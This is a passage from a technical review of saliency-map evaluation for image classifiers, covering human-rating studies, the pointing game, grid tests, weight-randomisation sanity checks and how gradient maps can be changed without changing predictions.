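The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has only 14×14 positions, so each covers a block of 16×16 pixels. To recover fine detail, Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the stripes matter for recognising this kind of cat, but the picture is weak evidence that the network used them. Guided backpropagation hardly changes with the class, so nearly all the class information comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map. If the Grad-CAM map for "tabby" also covered the cat, Guided Grad-CAM would show the same stripes for that class.

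Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was explaining. They took photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, and made maps with VGG-16 and AlexNet. They then showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked which of the two categories each map depicted. They used four methods to make maps for 90 image-category pairs, and each of the 360 maps received nine ratings.

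| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| DeconvNet | 53.33% |
| DeconvNet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 60.37% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

An early version of the paper gave 61.23% for both combined methods, and a later version corrected the DeconvNet figure to 60.37%. The other three figures did not change.

Guessing between two categories would be right 50% of the time. Guided backpropagation scored lower, at 44.44%, but this probably doesn't mean that its maps misled people. If the 810 ratings for each method were independent, the standard error around 50% would be 1.8 percentage points, and 44.44% would be clearly below chance. But nine people rated each map, and people looking at the same map tend to give the same answer. Treating the 90 pairs as the independent units gives a standard error of about 5 points, which makes the results for both guided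 backpropagation and DeconvNet compatible with guessing.

By the same rough calculation, raters' accuracy with Guided Grad-CAM was about two standard errors above chance. It was 16.79 percentage points higher than with guided backpropagation, but raters still named the wrong category almost four times in ten. The study didn't include Grad-CAM's plain heatmap, so we can't tell from it whether the added detail helped the raters or confused them.

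### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues (2016) devised an automatic test called the pointing game. It takes the map for an object known to be in the photograph and counts a hit if the map's highest point lies on an object of that kind. The score is the fraction of maps that hit.

A method can score a hit in this game while also highlighting the wrong object. In the 2×2 example without negative evidence, the cat map gives the cat 5 and the dog 3, so it peaks on the cat and scores a hit. The original game also tests only classes that are in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore computed maps for the network's top five predictions and treated a class as rejected if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%. The contrastive version of excitation backpropagation scored 60.30%, partly because it highlighted arbitrary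 regions for classes that were not in the picture.

The size of the target also affects the score. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, played the game on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a box around each object as the target. The boxes covered 59% of the picture on average and a random point scored 0.61, so a score of 0.65 is hardly better than chance.

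Ties for the maximum can also inflate a score. Quantus, a widely used software library for such tests, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that in maps made of uniform patches, hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum. Picking one of them at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score whole patches. Averaging all maps over the same 16×16-pixel blocks brought the leading methods' scores closer together. Grad-CAM was still among the leaders on ResNet-50, but two variants of LRP led on a vision transformer.

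The pointing game measures whether a map agrees with human labels, not whether it correctly describes the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a good map in this test as one that points to the evidence a person would choose. On PASCAL VOC and COCO, another collection of labelled photographs, the paper's own methods scored highest with VGG-16, although they use only the network's outputs and no gradients.

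### Grids of photographs

The main objection to all tests based on boxes or outlines is that they penalise a map for highlighting surroundings that the network uses, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, use a design that avoids part of this problem, the grid pointing game (GridPG). They join four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid, feed it to the network as one picture, and compute a map for each of the four classes. The score for a class is

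positive scores inside its own photograph ÷ positive scores in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. Since the whole photograph is the target, highlighting the leaf does not lower the score if the leaf is in the butterfly's photograph. In the cat-and-dog example, the CAM map without negative evidence would score 5/8, or 0.625.

Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. Photographs chosen this way can still contain evidence for each other's classes. One grid contained two dogs of different breeds, and the second dog raised the logit for the first dog's breed because they shared features. A map that correctly highlighted both dogs would lose points.

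Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter setting, DiFull, in which each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classifier's final part. The other three photographs cannot influence its logits, so any score outside the photograph whose class is being explained is certainly an error. To catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears, they put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. A third setting, DiPart, separates only the final part, so neighbouring photographs can still have some influence near their shared edges. Its results were very similar to DiFull's.

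Rao and colleagues used VGG11 and ResNet18, smaller versions of the networks above, and computed 2,000 maps per method in each setting. They computed every method's map at the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. They report the scores in plots instead of listing them, but the plots show a clear pattern.

| Method | GridPG at the input | GridPG at the last layer | DiFull |
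|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Poor | Very good, similar to Grad-CAM | Near perfect at all depths |
| Input gradient, guided backpropagation | Poor | Better than at the input | Near perfect at all depths |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Good | Worse than GridPG at the last layer |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | Lower than at later layers | Best of its three depths | Good, slightly lower at later layers |
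| RISE (covering random sets of patches) | Poor | Poor | Poor |

At the input, the gradient methods placed positive scores almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last layer, gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore comes from its usual position at that layer, where it only has to explain the final part of the network.

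The gradient methods get near-perfect DiFull scores because a pixel with no connection to the logit has a derivative of zero, so they cannot assign it any importance. Even guided backpropagation, which ignores the class, passes for this reason. DiFull tests whether a method assigns importance to pixels that had no influence, while GridPG tests class localisation.

Input-level maps do contain information about where each class is, but noise hides it. When Rao and colleagues blurred Integrated Gradients maps with a 257-pixel-wide filter, the maps scored higher on VGG11's grids than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning they succeeded and failed on the same grids more often. In one grid, gradient times input highlighted both a dog and a wolf, but after blurring, only the dog received positive scores.

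Blurring works because it lets positive and negative scores cancel. The scores around the right object have a positive sum, while those around the wrong object mostly cancel or have a negative sum. This agrees with the earlier finding that an input gradient can change sign from class to class while staying bright in the same places. Blurring also lowers the resolution, and each photograph in the grid was only 224 pixels wide to begin with.

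Whether blurring helps also depends on the network. Blurring gradient-times-input maps did not help on ResNet18, which uses batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values inside the network around zero. Rao and colleagues suspected that this scrambles the signs of the scores. When they added batch normalisation to VGG11, blurring stopped helping there too.

Even GridPG tests only an easy kind of discrimination. Most randomly chosen ImageNet classes look quite different from each other, so a method can do well by separating dogs from cars without being able to separate two breeds of dog. Williamson and colleagues found that several methods still gave largely overlapping maps for a photograph's two most likely classes on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

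### Where Grad-CAM goes wrong

In DiFull, Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the logit. This happens because the method's second step averages the derivatives over positions. Suppose a grid has cats at the top left and bottom right, and the classifier for the top left uses only that corner. The derivative for the whiskers map is 2 at the top left and 0 at the other three positions, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying the whiskers map by 0.5 gives both cats the same score. Layer-CAM, which skips the averaging, avoided this error in Rao and colleagues' test.

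The same error can occur in VGG-16, whose fully connected layers may treat a feature differently depending on its position. It can't occur at the last layer of a network that goes straight from average pooling to the logits, because the derivative is the same at every position.

A second problem is that a map can locate an object accurately and still reveal little about the model's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat-and-dog photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but VGG-16 then gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the cat and dog classes still located both animals. The researchers count this as robustness to such attacks. But the cat map explains only the cat logit, so it can be right about the cat while leaving out everything that made the model choose "airliner".

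### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven transformer-based ones. They used the pointing game and also measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline. The table gives some of their results, including those for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

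| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peak inside the box (random point: 0.61)** | | | | |
| Input gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| **Share inside the outline (random map: 0.18)** | | | | |
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

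The pointing game is a lenient test. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's peak was inside the box for nearly every photograph, but only about half of its total score was on the object. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than a random point. This network uses linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues think it spreads information over all positions, so that the last feature maps no longer show clearly where the object is. In 20 photographs, the strength of those features varied about half as much across positions as in Swin-B (0.29 against 0.56, relative to the mean).

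The ranking of methods on one network only weakly predicted their ranking on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35. But these figures measure how well a method finds an object more than how well it distinguishes classes. Nishankar and colleagues explained only the predicted class and took the absolute value of every score, so a method could do well by outlining the main object regardless of which class it was explaining.

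Grids are a better test of class localisation. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports grid scores for four vision transformers. Gradient times input scored 30% to 33%, and Integrated Gradients 32% to 40%. AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention, reached 58% on ViT-B but only 37% on DINO, a network that learned its features without labels. If each grid held four photographs, as in Rao and colleagues' test and an illustration in *How to Probe* (2025), chance would be 25%, and gradient times input would be only slightly better than chance. If each held nine, chance would be 11%.

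DAVE, the paper's own method, scored between 51% and 66%. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so the gradient has two parts, one for the effect of the current weights and one for how the weights would change with the input. DAVE drops the second part, which can change sharply after tiny changes to the image. It then averages the first part over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image and multiplies the result by the input.

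Changing the network made a larger difference. Wróbel and colleagues also tested two B-cos transformers, whose layers push the weights to align with the input during training. Gradient times input scored about 55% on both, while the networks' built-in explanations scored 80% and 88%. Using DAVE brought little further improvement, with scores of 84% and 88%.

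## Resetting the network's weights

Nie and colleagues left VGG-16's later layers random and compared the resulting maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this kind of comparison and scored the results numerically.

The weight randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, recomputes the saliency map for the same photograph and measures how similar the two maps are. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues reset the layer that produces the logits, then the layer below it, and so on down to the layer that takes in the pixels, computing a new map at each step. In another version, they reset one layer at a time and left the others trained.

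In the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and reset its weights in 17 steps. It also ran the test on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). It ran the label test only on the small networks.

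They measured similarity in four ways. Two were Spearman correlations, one between the signed scores and one between their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average, spread and pattern of two maps in small windows. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

| Method | After resetting the weights | After shuffling the labels |
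|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change reported | Changes, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change reported | |

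Adebayo and colleagues also randomly reset the weights of an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. For one X-ray, the guided backpropagation maps from before and after the reset were virtually indistinguishable.

### Multiplying by the input

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on Inception v3, the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation between absolute values stayed high. Adebayo and colleagues traced the high correlation to multiplying by the input. When they multiplied a fixed picture by random numbers instead of gradients, the picture's structure still dominated the product.

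The effect can be strong for a digit on a black background. Suppose 80% of the pixels are background with a value of 0 and the rest are ink with a value of 1. Multiplying the picture by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two products whose absolute values have a Spearman correlation of about 0.98, because every background pixel ranks below every ink pixel in both. The correlation between the signed products is about 0.

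Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that the input's structure makes such maps look alike whatever the network's weights are. They also found that the conclusions for images do not apply directly to text. For these two methods, then, much of the information about the network is in the sign, which a heatmap of absolute values discards.

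### Why the last layer matters most

A network's weights hold everything it has learned about its classes, so a saliency map that stays the same when the weights are randomized cannot be showing anything the network learned about them. The map may still highlight the right object, but an edge detector often does too, and it uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps were strikingly similar to an edge detector's output.

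Resetting only the last layer tests most directly whether a map reflects the choice between classes. The logit of class k is wₖ · h plus a constant, where h contains the activations of the layer below, which all classes share, and wₖ contains the weights for class k. Replacing wₖ with the weights of class j gives the map for class j, and replacing it with random numbers gives the map for a class that does not exist. If a method's map does not depend on wₖ, neither replacement can change it.

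The last-layer reset therefore tests class sensitivity, the first meaning of "class-discriminative". Deeper resets test whether the map depends on learned features at all. Neither test measures class localisation or predictive relevance.

*When Explanations Lie*, by Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf, provides evidence for this link. On 200 ImageNet photographs, the researchers compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, and also reset VGG-16's weights from the top layer down. Both tests split the methods into the same two groups. In the class comparison, one group produced almost identical maps (SSIM very close to 1), while the other group's SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. A variant of LRP that keeps only positive contributions produced practically the same maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

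### Products of non-negative matrices

The part of a logit that LRP assigns to a unit is the unit's relevance. In the positive-only variant, unit j hands each lower unit i the share

(wᵢⱼhᵢ)⁺ ÷ Σₖ (wₖⱼhₖ)⁺

where hᵢ is the activation of the lower unit, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and ⁺ turns negative numbers into zero. The shares for one layer form a matrix without negative entries. The map is the product of all these matrices, applied to a starting vector that selects the class.

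Suppose a network has two units in every layer. In each layer, unit 1 gets 70% of its positive input from lower unit 1 and 30% from lower unit 2, while unit 2 gets 40% and 60%, in the same order. The matrix has rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). Relevance starts in unit 1 for class A and in unit 2 for class B.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
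| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer reduces the gap between the two classes to 30% of what it was. After five layers, the two classes have nearly the same map. The columns of the product matrix are then almost equal, so the matrix is close to rank one. The last layer can still change the length of the result or reverse its sign, but scaling the map for display removes the difference in length.

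This happens because a non-negative matrix can only form positive mixtures of its columns, so the results lie between those columns. Each further layer narrows the range. Negative entries can prevent this narrowing. If the 0.4 in the example becomes −0.4, five layers turn the two starting vectors into (−0.141, 0.123) and (−0.164, −0.182), which are still almost at right angles.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit. The proof excludes limits with a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. The 2×2 identity matrix, for example, has columns at right angles and never mixes its two inputs. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. A 1×1 convolution does not mix positions, so the product converges separately at each position. Larger filters overlap and gradually mix positions.

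Real networks have finitely many layers, so the researchers also measured how closely the relevance vectors converge in practice. They fed random relevance vectors into a late layer, passed them back and computed the cosine between the resulting vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified backward rules reached a median cosine of at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network, the cosine for the positive-only LRP variant came within a millionth of 1.

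| How the rank-one argument applies | Methods |
|---|---|
| The theorem covers them | Positive-only LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation |
| They converge in measurements, without a complete proof | PatternAttribution, LRP with a smaller weight on negative contributions |
| They fail the reset for a different reason | Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad |
| They do not converge | Input gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT |

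Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad (a variant that deletes the weakest signals) apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices and the theorem does not apply. Nie and colleagues' image-recovery theorem explains how guided backpropagation behaves in random networks. Zheng and colleagues' alignment argument also covers RectGrad.

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for a photograph with those for a reference image. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but each can feed into the other at the next layer. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

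Changing the rule only in the last layers did not solve the problem. One popular combination uses the equivalent of gradient times input in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. After a reset, its VGG-16 maps changed mainly in how bright each region was. The details inside the regions stayed the same because the convolutional part had already converged. Such a map can show roughly where the evidence lies even when its fine lines have nothing to do with the class.

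### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the maps of a trained network and a random one can match even when the saliency method is sound. The digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so a correct map of the trained network highlights it. If the random network also responds to the digit, its map looks the same, and the match can't be used to judge the method. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they often have one centred object.

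The task is a confounder because it determines both the weights that training produces and the pictures in the test. Yona and Greenfeld separate the two influences by comparing the trained and random networks' maps for each task and averaging the differences over all tasks that could include the picture. Adebayo and colleagues' test uses only one standard task at a time.

They therefore designed tasks in which part of the picture is irrelevant. In one, a network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing. For ordinary digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In another, they placed a rectangle or a circle beside some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and their input gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object each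 was trained to identify.

They also paired small ImageNet photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso from the first group and a baboon from the second. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map for the example pair highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a network with random weights and a network without the fine-tuning highlighted both photographs.

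These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2018 results, but not that it depends on the class. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whose convolutional layers had learned to respond to different features. Nie and colleagues had already found that training the convolutional layers changes the guided map, while training the fully connected layers hardly affects it. A network that can classify its images without using the baboon can learn to suppress it in the early layers, and the guided map can then lack the baboon whichever of the five labels it is computed for.

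Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model. But they conclude that the weight-resetting test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate the methods, since both methods they tested passed. In a related dispute, the verdict on guided backpropagation may not hold for agents.

### Noise and surviving activations

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) questions the test's design. It starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation's maps changed less after a reset than those of the input gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which counts against guided backpropagation. But blurring the 30 regions ranked highest by guided backpropagation or by several LRP variants lowered the network's confidence much more than blurring the regions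 ranked highest by the other three methods. Most of the paper's authors had helped to devise LRP, which does poorly in reset tests, but readers can check the mathematics for themselves.

Their first objection is that noise gets the best possible score. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the score.

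If a method draws the same noise-free outline before and after the reset, the correlation between the two maps is 1. If each map also contains independent noise with the same variance as the outline, the correlation falls to about 0.5, and with three times that variance it falls to 0.25. The outline is equally insensitive to the weights in each case, but the noisier method appears better. Consistent with this, when Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their four similarity measures by comparing gradient maps with pure noise, the average similarity was almost exactly zero on all of them.

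The other objection is that resetting the network from the top leaves much of it unchanged, so a correct map should also stay partly the same. In the fur-and-whiskers model, suppose the reset changes the cat logit's weights for fur, whiskers and floppy ears from (3, 2, 0) to (−1, 2.5, 0.7). Gradient times input then changes from (3, 2, 0) to (−1, 2.5, 0). The score for floppy ears correctly stays at zero because the cat in the photograph has none.

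Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a layer has equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are five times as large. If the strong ones together contribute a positive amount to the next unit, the weak ones turn the total negative in only about 6% of random draws of the weights. Binder and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single unit. In VGG-16, they kept the first 12 layers and reset the rest. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent in the LRP maps, while grass and water stayed faint.

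In residual networks such as ResNet-34, skip connections carry a copy of the activations past each block of layers. Binder and colleagues reset one late convolutional layer and found that the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with their old values. The network had hardly changed, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

These arguments justify some similarity between the maps before and after a reset, but not near-identical maps. In the fur example, the score for fur changes sign, so a method that showed no change would be wrong. A simpler explanation for the conflict with the blurring test is that a map that outlines the main object can do well on predictive relevance without being class-sensitive. Binder and colleagues accept the reset as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map, but reject using it to rank the methods that pass.

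### Repairing the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix these faults with a smooth version of the test. It averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing them, which removes some of the noise. It also resets the network from the bottom up, so that trained early layers no longer pass their features to random later ones.

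On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made the input gradient's maps from before and after a reset considerably more similar, while the similarity barely changed for guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP. Noise had therefore made the gradient seem more sensitive to the weights than it is. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removed accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, though some noise may remain.

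The efficient version does not compare the two maps directly. It measures each map's complexity, ξ, as the entropy of a histogram of its scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. It then computes

(ξ after a full reset − ξ before) ÷ ξ before

The test assumes that a random network contains less information, so its map should look more random. The score is the relative rise in the map's entropy after the weights are reset. For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. A method that always returns noise scores about 0, which removes its unfair advantage. Across ten methods and four combinations of network and dataset, no method was consistently best.

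This version also has a flaw, because a histogram shows how often each score occurs but not where. If a reset moved all the highlighting to different pixels without changing how often each score occurs, the result would also be 0.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) confirms that the result of a reset test depends heavily on how the maps are compared. It tests a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map. After a full reset, the old and new maps had a cosine of 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Cosine is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the vectors (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.98, although they rank their entries in opposite orders.

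*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the test to Integrated Gradients in a weather model and uses Pearson instead of Spearman correlation. Most inputs in that model have scores near zero, which would inflate a rank correlation, as the black background does in images of digits. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. It keeps the Spearman correlation between absolute values, but Hedström and colleagues point out that unrelated noise also minimises rank correlation.

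### Which of the 2018 results hold

The claim that guided backpropagation maps never change was partly due to a programming error. Sixt and colleagues obtained different maps and confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the reset reached the early layers. With correct code, resetting VGG-16's last layer still left the guided backpropagation map unchanged. The claim therefore still holds for the layers that turn features into class scores, which are the ones that matter for class sensitivity.

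DeconvNet also fails, as Sixt and colleagues reported after the 2018 test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits this result to Adebayo and colleagues, but they tested guided backpropagation, not DeconvNet.

The input gradient's success in the reset test means less than it first seemed to. Its map does depend on the weights, as its definition guarantees, but its low similarity scores are partly due to noise. Grad-CAM's success also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM after a reset was about as high as guided backpropagation's. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves.

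The 2018 paper itself reported the main qualification to its finding on Integrated Gradients, which is that the signed correlation dropped to zero. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly replied the same year that the method passes if the test keeps the signs. The warning about absolute values still holds, but it applies as much to drawing the map with absolute values as to the method.

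Researchers still use the weight test, some more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) resets VGG-16's last three layers but treats the outcome only as a complementary diagnostic because of Binder and colleagues' objections. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both of the 2018 tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

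## Changing the gradient without changing the prediction

A reset test changes what a network has learned and checks whether its saliency maps change too. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) instead showed how to give a network's logit gradients any structure without changing any of its output probabilities. A logit gradient therefore can't depend only on what makes the network choose one class over another.

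### Adding one function to every logit

Suppose we add the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every input. But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier gives class A the logit x₁ and class B the logit −x₁. We then add 100x₂ to both logits.

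| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | x₁ | x₁ + 100x₂ |
| Logit of B | −x₁ | −x₁ + 100x₂ |
| Gradient of A's logit | (1, 0) | (1, 100) |
| Gradient of B's logit | (−1, 0) | (−1, 100) |
| Gradient of A's logit minus B's | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability of A when x₁ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The second pixel doesn't affect the prediction in either version, but it dominates both maps after the change. Fur had the same effect on a smaller scale in the cat-and-dog model. The L2 distance between the two gradients, which Nie and colleagues used to measure class sensitivity, is 2 both before and after the change, so it would not detect the change. The heatmaps of the two gradients would now look identical.

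Wang and Wang make the same point with a linear model. Raising one feature's weight by the same amount for every class changes that feature's score in every single-class explanation, but does not change the model's predictions.

This shows what could happen in a network, not what training usually produces. The training loss doesn't depend on g, so it neither favors nor penalizes a shared term. But plain gradient descent limits one source of it. At each step, the changes to the last layer's weights sum to zero across the classes, because the predicted probabilities and the correct ones both sum to 1. The average of the classes' weights therefore stays where it started, or shrinks if the training includes weight decay. This makes a large term shared by all 1,000 ImageNet classes unlikely in a standard classifier, though a few breeds of dog may well share one. Networks that score actions lack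 this limit if they learn without a softmax, and their scores can share a term because a situation can be good or bad for an agent whatever it does next.

### A model of the data inside the classifier

If logit gradients can look like anything, why do those of ordinary networks show recognisable objects? Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also describe what pictures of each class look like. They treat each logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant:

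p(x, y = i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

Here fᵢ is the logit of class i and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the classifier's usual softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of fᵢ is also the gradient of log p(x | y = i). It points towards pictures that are more typical of class i under this implicit density model.

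The logit gradient then splits into two parts:

∇fᵢ(x) = ∇ log p(i | x) + ∇ log p(x)

The first part concerns the choice of class, and the second concerns how common the picture is overall. Adding g to every logit changes only the second part. In the two-pixel example at x₁ = 1, A's gradient of (1, 100) is the sum of (0.24, 0) from the first part and (0.76, 100) from the second. On this account, a logit map may clearly show a dog because the network has learned what dogs look like, whether or not the features in the map separate dogs from other classes.

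To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks whose implicit model fitted the data better or worse. They used score matching, which fits the gradient of the model's log density to that of the data. The true gradient is unknown, but the average squared error equals, up to a constant, the average over the data of

(sum of the second derivatives of log p) + ½ (squared length of its gradient)

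Making this small places the training pictures near peaks of the density, where the slope is flat and the surface curves downwards. The constant Z drops out. Computing second derivatives takes a lot of processing, so the researchers estimated their sum from the average change in the logit when they added a little noise to the picture. They also penalised very large values of this sum, because otherwise the density can collapse into a spike at each training picture.

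They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. "Anti-score-matching" pushes the second derivatives up instead of down, which worsens the fit. The gradient penalty only discourages large logit gradients. To test what each network had learned about its classes, they started from random pixels, raised a class's logit by gradient ascent, and classified the resulting image with a separately trained network.

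| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks produced maps that looked more like the objects, and the anti-score-matched network produced the noisiest maps. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels ranked lowest in each map with the image's mean value, the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept more of their accuracy.

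These results fit the proposal but do not establish it. The gradient penalty is not explicitly designed to model the data, yet it produced the most recognisable images. Score matching also penalises long gradients, so smoothness alone might explain both improvements. Anti-score-matching makes the logits more sharply curved, which by itself would make their gradients noisier. The effect also depends on two training constants. Of 20 combinations, 13 gave more recognisable images than the standard network and seven gave less recognisable ones, although training had largely failed in two of those seven. The best combination reached 85.64% for recognisability, with an accuracy of 75.37%.

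The standard network is a more direct problem for the proposal, which set out to explain that network's gradients. Its implicit model gave noisy pictures a higher density than real ones, so it was a poor model of the data. Srinivas and Fleuret call the alignment a possible cause and do not explain why ordinary training would produce it.

Another version of the pixel test used all four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to delete for the standard ResNet. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks' gradients did better than the ResNet's own. Another network's gradient can't describe the ResNet's reasoning more faithfully than the ResNet's own gradient does. These gradients probably did better because they outlined the object more cleanly, which is enough for good predictive relevance.

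Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. They also recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit. The change in a logit is a ratio of densities in the implicit model, and a term added to every class's logit can alter it as freely as it alters the gradient.

### Explaining a difference or a probability

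The simplest solution is to explain the difference between two logits rather than a single logit. The added function cancels, since (fᵢ + g) − (fⱼ + g) = fᵢ − fⱼ, and so does its gradient. Wang and Wang point out that a classifier with one output and a sigmoid, the usual design for two classes, already does this. Its single weight vector corresponds to the difference between the two weight vectors in a softmax classifier, so an explanation of its output is contrastive.

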